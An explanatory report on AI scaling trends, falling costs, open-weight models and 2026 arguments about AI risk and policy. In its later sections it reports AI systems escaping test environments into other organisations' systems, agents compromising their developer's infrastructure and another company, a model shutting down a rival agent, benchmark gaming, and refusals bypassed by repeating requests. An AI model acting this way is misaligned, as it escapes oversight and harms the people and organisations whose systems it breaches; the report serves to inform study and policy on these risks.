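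Epoch AI tracks the effect with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale to compare models from different periods. On this scale GPT-4 has 126 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130, and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set a record when they came out, one to the ten from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and the other to 13 reasoning models, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Scores rose by 6 points a year in the older group and by 14 among the reasoning models. The reasoning line also began about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

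The trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models overlap by only a few months, because Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Other changes after 2024 could therefore also have made the later line steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compares how well each predicts later results. A pair of lines did best on three of four measures, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. Developers also began using more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two.

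The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. But the three measures that showed acceleration are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

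### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the scaling debate

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pre-training run. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, more than any earlier non-reasoning model, but OpenAI's own o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Newspapers had been reporting since the previous autumn that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5's poor reception seemed to confirm those reports. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI judged the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

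GPT-5 followed in August. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Tripling post-training therefore added little to the total, and with the new methods it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance, for example by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead of $200 million and $2 million. These figures are not OpenAI's actual costs, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably cost closer to the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4.

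This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI says post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model. People also have to design good problems for the model to practise on. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models and from customers who had expected a GPT-5 since 2023, so it scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

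Chips were also scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Pre-training a model with 10^27 FLOP, the next step in the old GPT sequence, would have occupied around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips for its users and experiments. OpenAI's research remained expensive despite the saving on the final run. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

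Cheap gains of this kind are limited. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would double a developer's whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not disclose the figures needed to check this. According to the web page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train" in April 2026, which fits the forecast that companies would return to larger pre-training runs.

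### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the clearest public example of how much post-training could add. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by a count of operations, ten times as much as GPT-3. The company estimated the cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

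The arithmetic supports this low figure, which some people doubted. At about a third of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a normal utilisation, 2.8 million chip-hours yield 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 cost about an eleventh of the leaked $63 million for GPT-4, also at rental prices, and scored seven points higher on Epoch AI's index.

The stated cost covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and tests of designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and doesn't show what a rival would have to spend to do the same. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost about $50 million to buy at the H100's price of about $25,000 each.

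In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, which again excludes the earlier experiments and the cost of training V3 itself. R1 has as many parameters as V3 but scored 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3. At the older models' rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about a year. R1 was level with or slightly ahead of GPT-4.5, which came out a month later and cost far more to train.

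### The falling price of a given score

A smaller model that matches a larger one is cheaper to run, and prices have fallen accordingly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Chips gave about 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, and the remaining factor of almost nine came from smaller and more efficient models, better software and competition between sellers.

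Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for 30 cents a question, and in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the date they give is the release date of the smaller o3-mini. The price fell 725-fold in about 17 months, or almost 100-fold a year, which is much faster than the average. Prices fall fastest, at about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it.

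The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Roodman and Bye measured it directly only from 2023 onwards and relied on coarser evidence for the two years before. Some benchmarks contain random elements that make it harder to train a model specifically for the test, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on benchmarks without them. Part of the measured fall may therefore come from models that do well on the test but not on much else.

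Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites separate estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the benchmark.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and found that the rate of decline depended heavily on how it was measured. Prices fell by about 10% a year when Zhu followed each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half when Zhu compared models of equal quality. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Removing benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the quality-adjusted rate of decline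 by two-thirds of its original value.

These results can all be right. Roodman and Bye track the price of a fixed result for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that delivers it, while Zhu's figures reflect the whole market, including people who move to newer models and pay for longer answers. The price of a fixed result is the better guide to how soon people with little money will be able to afford a particular ability, while Zhu's price per task is better for estimating what companies will spend on AI.

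### Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth

If capability keeps getting cheaper, developers with small budgets might eventually catch up with the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, set out a simple model of that race. They take a scaling law of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ compute^0.155

Here 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year, which at the start buys about 10^20 FLOP. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the effective compute that $1,000 buys grows 3.9-fold a year. The leading developer also starts at $1,000 and gets the same improvements, but it raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

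The gap between their losses after t years is then:

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years since the start | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. After that, the leader is so close to the floor of 1.7 that extra spending hardly helps, while the small developer still gains from each improvement in chips and algorithms. At ten years the leader is spending 340,000 times as much as the small developer for a smaller advantage than it had after one year. Gundlach and colleagues start the race in 2017, when $1,000 was a leading budget, so the tenth year is 2027, and $340 million is about what a large training run costs today. Spending could not grow 3.6-fold a year for another ten years, since it would pass $100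 trillion, but the result barely changed when they let spending level off after five years. With Kaplan and colleagues' older exponent, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

People who only want to use a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can get at a fixed price per token grows ninefold every year. Under the rule that the best size grows with the square root of training compute, a model nine times larger needs about 81 times as much compute. The model a user can afford therefore gains on the best one very quickly, until the user can afford the best one.

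All of this assumes that algorithmic improvements reach everyone at once, but leading developers now keep most of theirs secret. It also assumes that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this could be wrong, because a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them. Even a slight advantage could matter in contests such as cyberattack and defence. These conclusions may also not hold for reinforcement learning, in which the model is no longer learning to imitate a fixed body of text.

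Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens quickly drew close to the best ones, but the gap for models with 7 billion parameters stayed the same or widened. Any test with a maximum score also makes the leaders look closer to other models once they approach that maximum.

If they are right, a few large companies will hold the most capable models for a limited period, which they call a "governance window". Rules aimed at those companies would work during that period, but afterwards the same abilities would be widely available. Their model does not estimate how harmful those abilities would be.

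### Trillion-parameter open models

The largest open-weight models have grown, while other models have matched earlier performance at smaller sizes. The table gives each model's score on Epoch AI's index and the highest score of any model at that date.

| Open-weight model | Release | Total parameters | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 133.1 | 142.7 (o1) | 9.6 |
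| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 139.7 | 142.7 (o1) | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 140.6 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 149.2 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 5.2 |

Total parameters grew 4.2-fold in under 19 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is a little faster than the square root of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Mixture of experts makes this possible. At one byte each, K3's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as 35 H100 chips can hold, so few people can run the model on their own machines, although anyone may download it.

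The gap to the best closed model was narrowest for R1, just after DeepSeek adopted the new post-training methods, and widest for V4-Pro. The race in *Meek Models* might instead suggest a steady narrowing. The table is a weak test of Gundlach and colleagues' model, though, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are not meek developers in the paper's sense.

Size also explains little of the difference between the scores. Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking, a version of K2 trained to reason, scored 146.1 in November 2025 with the same trillion parameters. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, scored 145.0, higher than the original K2 and about the same as o1. An updated V4 Pro in August scored six points higher than the April version. The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day in July, and Inkling-Small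 scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error.

Larger models still have advantages that such an index can miss, including how many facts they store. K3's score also suggests that adding parameters was improving models again. K3 scored almost seven points higher than Moonshot AI's previous model, K2.7 Code, released five weeks earlier. That gain equals half a year's progress for the leading models. Moonshot AI presumably changed its training methods too, so the added parameters would not account for all of it.

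### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gave outsiders evidence about the company's pre-training that they had lacked since GPT-4. It charts how well each OpenAI model since GPT-3.5 predicts text after pre-training alone. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling laws, and lower values mean better prediction. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports.

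| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably "transformative" |

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The figures, for which lower is better, began to improve with GPT-5.3, fell sharply by GPT-6.2, and are lower still for an unreleased model. OpenAI attributes the steep gain of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to AI systems that help design new models.

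The flat stretch in log-perplexity is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from outside pre-training. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with almost the same log-perplexity. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5, again with similar log-perplexity.

Pachocki argues that pre-training nevertheless creates the abilities that later training brings out. GPT-4 could already reason step by step to some extent, and OpenAI built its reasoning models on that. He expects AI to speed up research on pre-training, possibly as early as 2027, and doubts that work on controlling models will keep pace. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other figures, and not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor models better. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring models by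 reading their written reasoning.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as the basis for such a limit, because a better algorithm can keep a model under a compute threshold but not under a limit on the loss. Scaling laws also predict the loss, so a developer would know roughly when a planned run was about to exceed the limit.

The main weakness of a limit on perplexity, visible in OpenAI's own data, is that it would have registered almost nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models learned to do hard mathematics and programming. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity at all. He concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value, so a limit at 0.70 would mark a point where surprises are likely without identifying them. Hooker made the same complaint about the choice of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Mowshowitz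 adds that pre-training and mathematical ability improved together when nearly everything was improving, which does not prove that one caused the other.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the model with longer tokens looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it may not show some of the progress made during the flat stretch.

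The sample of text is also small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. A sample of code is also a poor test of general ability, as OpenAI says of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which saw little code in training. A company could stay within a limit by leaving code out of pre-training and adding it later.

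Microsoft avoided these difficulties. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. Suleyman suggested that other companies report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so does not depend on the tokenizer. They would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

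Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if nobody could yet compare them with OpenAI's, because the changes between a company's successive models are already informative. Anthropic has said it prefers to test capabilities directly. It may also have a legal reason to wait, since it went public in November and American securities rules restrict what it can announce until 14 December.

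## 2026: from growth figures to claims about security

Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity is one of many attempts to infer danger from a measure of scale. Bender, Weidinger, Ganguli and their colleagues made similar arguments in 2021 and 2022, and Huang and colleagues ended their account of the growth in large models by raising concerns about security. By 2026 there were at least five such arguments. Each starts from a trend that outsiders have measured and needs a further claim to support its conclusion about harm.

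| Argument | What has grown | Further claim it needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training compute of the leading models | More compute makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm | Each generation is more dangerous than the last |
| Numbers | Large models and the organisations that build them | Every extra model is another chance for misuse or failure | Harmful incidents will become more common |
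| Theft | The cost of training a leading model | Thieves want costly models, and defences do not improve as fast | Someone will steal a leading model |
| Open weights | The ability of downloadable models, which match closed ones within months | Nobody can recall a downloaded model or keep its safeguards in place | Dangerous abilities soon reach everyone |
| Competition | Investment in AI companies | The money makes delay expensive | Companies move faster than their safeguards |

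### Compute, capability and harm

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and the scaling laws give good reason to expect more compute to lower the loss. But the clearest sign of faster progress in 2026, reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had little to do with training compute. METR is a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report the main finding that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause. Its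 best guess was that AI was helping to improve AI.

Figures for training compute don't show this doubling. Computing power still matters, but some of it now goes into running AI agents that do research, and no model's training total includes that compute. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Before June, the agents had done less work than the researchers. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

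METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Outsiders also cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

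The link between capability and harm is easiest to test for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

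AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one of Windows' main protections was off, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also does not show how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI does not publish its models' training compute.

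Whether a capable model causes a disaster also depends on its tendencies and on the people guarding it. In August Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

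This judgement supports the argument from compute better than any growth figure does. If a model is safe because it cannot yet do great harm, it will need safeguards to stay safe as its capability grows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a second such warning. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

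According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, partly because of how its Claude Mythos 5 model behaved in tests designed to draw out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

Nobody has a settled way to turn such observations into a probability of disaster. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the field needs much more published evidence before anyone can usefully verify companies' safety claims.

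The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in use. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for proof they may act too late, and if they act early they may adopt rules that do not work.

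### More models and more incidents

The number of large models has risen by any count that isn't limited to notable ones. But the argument that more models mean more risk also depends on each new model adding a similar amount of risk, and Hugging Face downloads show that most models have few users. A single popular chatbot can do far more harm than a thousand adapted copies of a Qwen model that nobody downloads.

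One way to check the conclusion is to count incidents. Stanford HAI's AI Index lists 233 recorded AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases largely from news reports. Uploads to Hugging Face rose 57% in the same year, but the similar percentages do not show that one rise caused the other. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of notable models fell slightly while corporate investment in AI more than doubled. Wider use of AI or closer attention from journalists could also explain the rise in incidents. The total counts a faked video and a fatal accident equally, so it does not show whether incidents became more serious.

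*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Falkman Olsson and Edelman, 2026) compared polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September, after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Surveys do not depend on what journalists choose to cover.

Polls like these can miss a substantial change. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October poll of 2,015 adults from a panel recruited through a random sample of addresses. If the June and September polls were about as large, and 10% of people reported an incident in June, an increase of up to nearly two percentage points by September could have been due to chance. Two percentage points is about five million American adults. A survey of individuals might also miss attacks on companies and governments.

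The September poll came before what some call "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure often means that defenders found the flaw first, and it is not itself an attack. Lambert thinks that reports of overstretched security teams may be a sign that the system is working.

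Access to better models can itself increase the number of disclosures. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on 13 large American companies that received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies without access, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China.

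The best-known failures of 2026 came from large companies, not from the growing number of small developers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Large companies may investigate and report more than small ones do, but these cases are still poor evidence that risk rises with the number of developers.

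### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. It also defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those states' highest-priority operations.

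The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5× a year, which supports the claim that they are becoming more expensive. But a model's value to a thief falls quickly. Better chips and algorithms make the same budget about four times as effective each year, so repeating a $500 million training run a year later would cost around $125 million. Open-weight models also catch up within months, so a thief mainly gains a head start. Rising training costs therefore make theft more tempting mainly while a model is new.

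Larger models are slightly easier to protect from theft, because their files take longer to copy. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2 is 6 gigabytes, which takes 48 seconds to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take more than six hours. An intruder who kept to a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need 26 days. Anthropic used this fact in 2025 when it limited how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

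Growth figures don't show whether defences are keeping up. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety precautions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic calls for protection against insiders in the new version, recommends that the whole industry guard against them, up to and including the chief executive, and cites RAND's SL4. Mowshowitz considers the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

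Since RAND's report, developers have also had to protect their systems from the models they are training, which may understand those systems well and can work on them for hours at a time. The Next Web reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Open-weight models

The claim best supported by measurements is that open-weight models soon match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matched on the same tests.

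The main test had 70 tasks. Someone with some technical background could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

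AISI also tested how far the models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that was not a leading model at the time. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

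Other measurements roughly agree:

- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined scores from several cybersecurity benchmarks. They found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.
- On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index.
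- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".
- The evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks, and Mediafax reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. On the harder network, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27.

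The gap in months between open-weight and closed models depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Comparing release dates also understates the gap, because closed models exist before the public can use them. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in February but did not make one generally available until June.

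The largest open-weight models do not fit on ordinary computers, but people can rent them cheaply, so their size does little to restrict misuse. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attack run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

The claim that nobody can recall an open-weight model does not depend on trend data, because a developer has no control over copies on other people's machines. It cannot monitor use, ban users or add filters there, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, repeating a refused task a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

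These abilities have some practical value to attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

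This is the best supported of the five arguments. The evidence shows that cyber abilities found only in closed models reach downloadable ones in roughly four to seven months, and that their release cannot be undone. It does not yet show how much damage follows, and the polls cannot establish this. AISI tested only cyber abilities, so its figures may not apply to biology or other fields.

### Money and haste

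Companies invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than in 2024, according to Lynch. The evidence for the claim that this money makes them careless is mostly testimony and examples of their behaviour.

Some of that evidence comes from inside the companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He blamed the companies' culture. Investment may affect that culture, but a resignation letter is not enough to establish how much.

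Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's case against the company cited $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop by itself when it cannot show that the risks are under control.

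Amodei replied by pointing to decisions that had put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage in the same year. It kept its Mythos models from the general public between February and June, and so probably lost much of a lead of several months. Its safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough to block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a careful company does far more to raise standards across the industry if its models are among the best, which is itself a reason to keep up with competitors.

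Both lists describe the same company in a year when its funding was growing rapidly. They are compatible with investment causing haste, and with investment paying for precautions that a poorer company could not afford. OpenAI, for example, uses an additional 20% of computing for safety monitoring. Separating these effects would require comparing companies under different levels of financial pressure, or the same company before and after a large investment, using the same measure of safety. Nobody appears to have done this.

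### What governments and companies did

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of a general worry about what a better text generator might do, whereas Anthropic had found that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June also applied to particular models, not to every model above a certain size.

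In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs so that work on safeguards could catch up. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

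On 7 August, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell 59.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. Computing for other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on GPT-6 Astra but freed its chips for other models, so it did little to reduce OpenAI's overall use of computing.

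On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it has four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of the board in charge of the whole process. The accord sets no limit on compute, parameters or perplexity. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

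The government and the companies added deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

Such measures address the arguments about capability and haste, because they require someone other than a model's developers to examine it. Policy is weakest on open weights, the danger with the firmest evidence. These measures do little about it, because a company can monitor a model during training but not the copies that other people run. The Next Web reports that a separate White House framework, which reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, does not yet cover open-source models.

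### Whether alarm protects the largest companies

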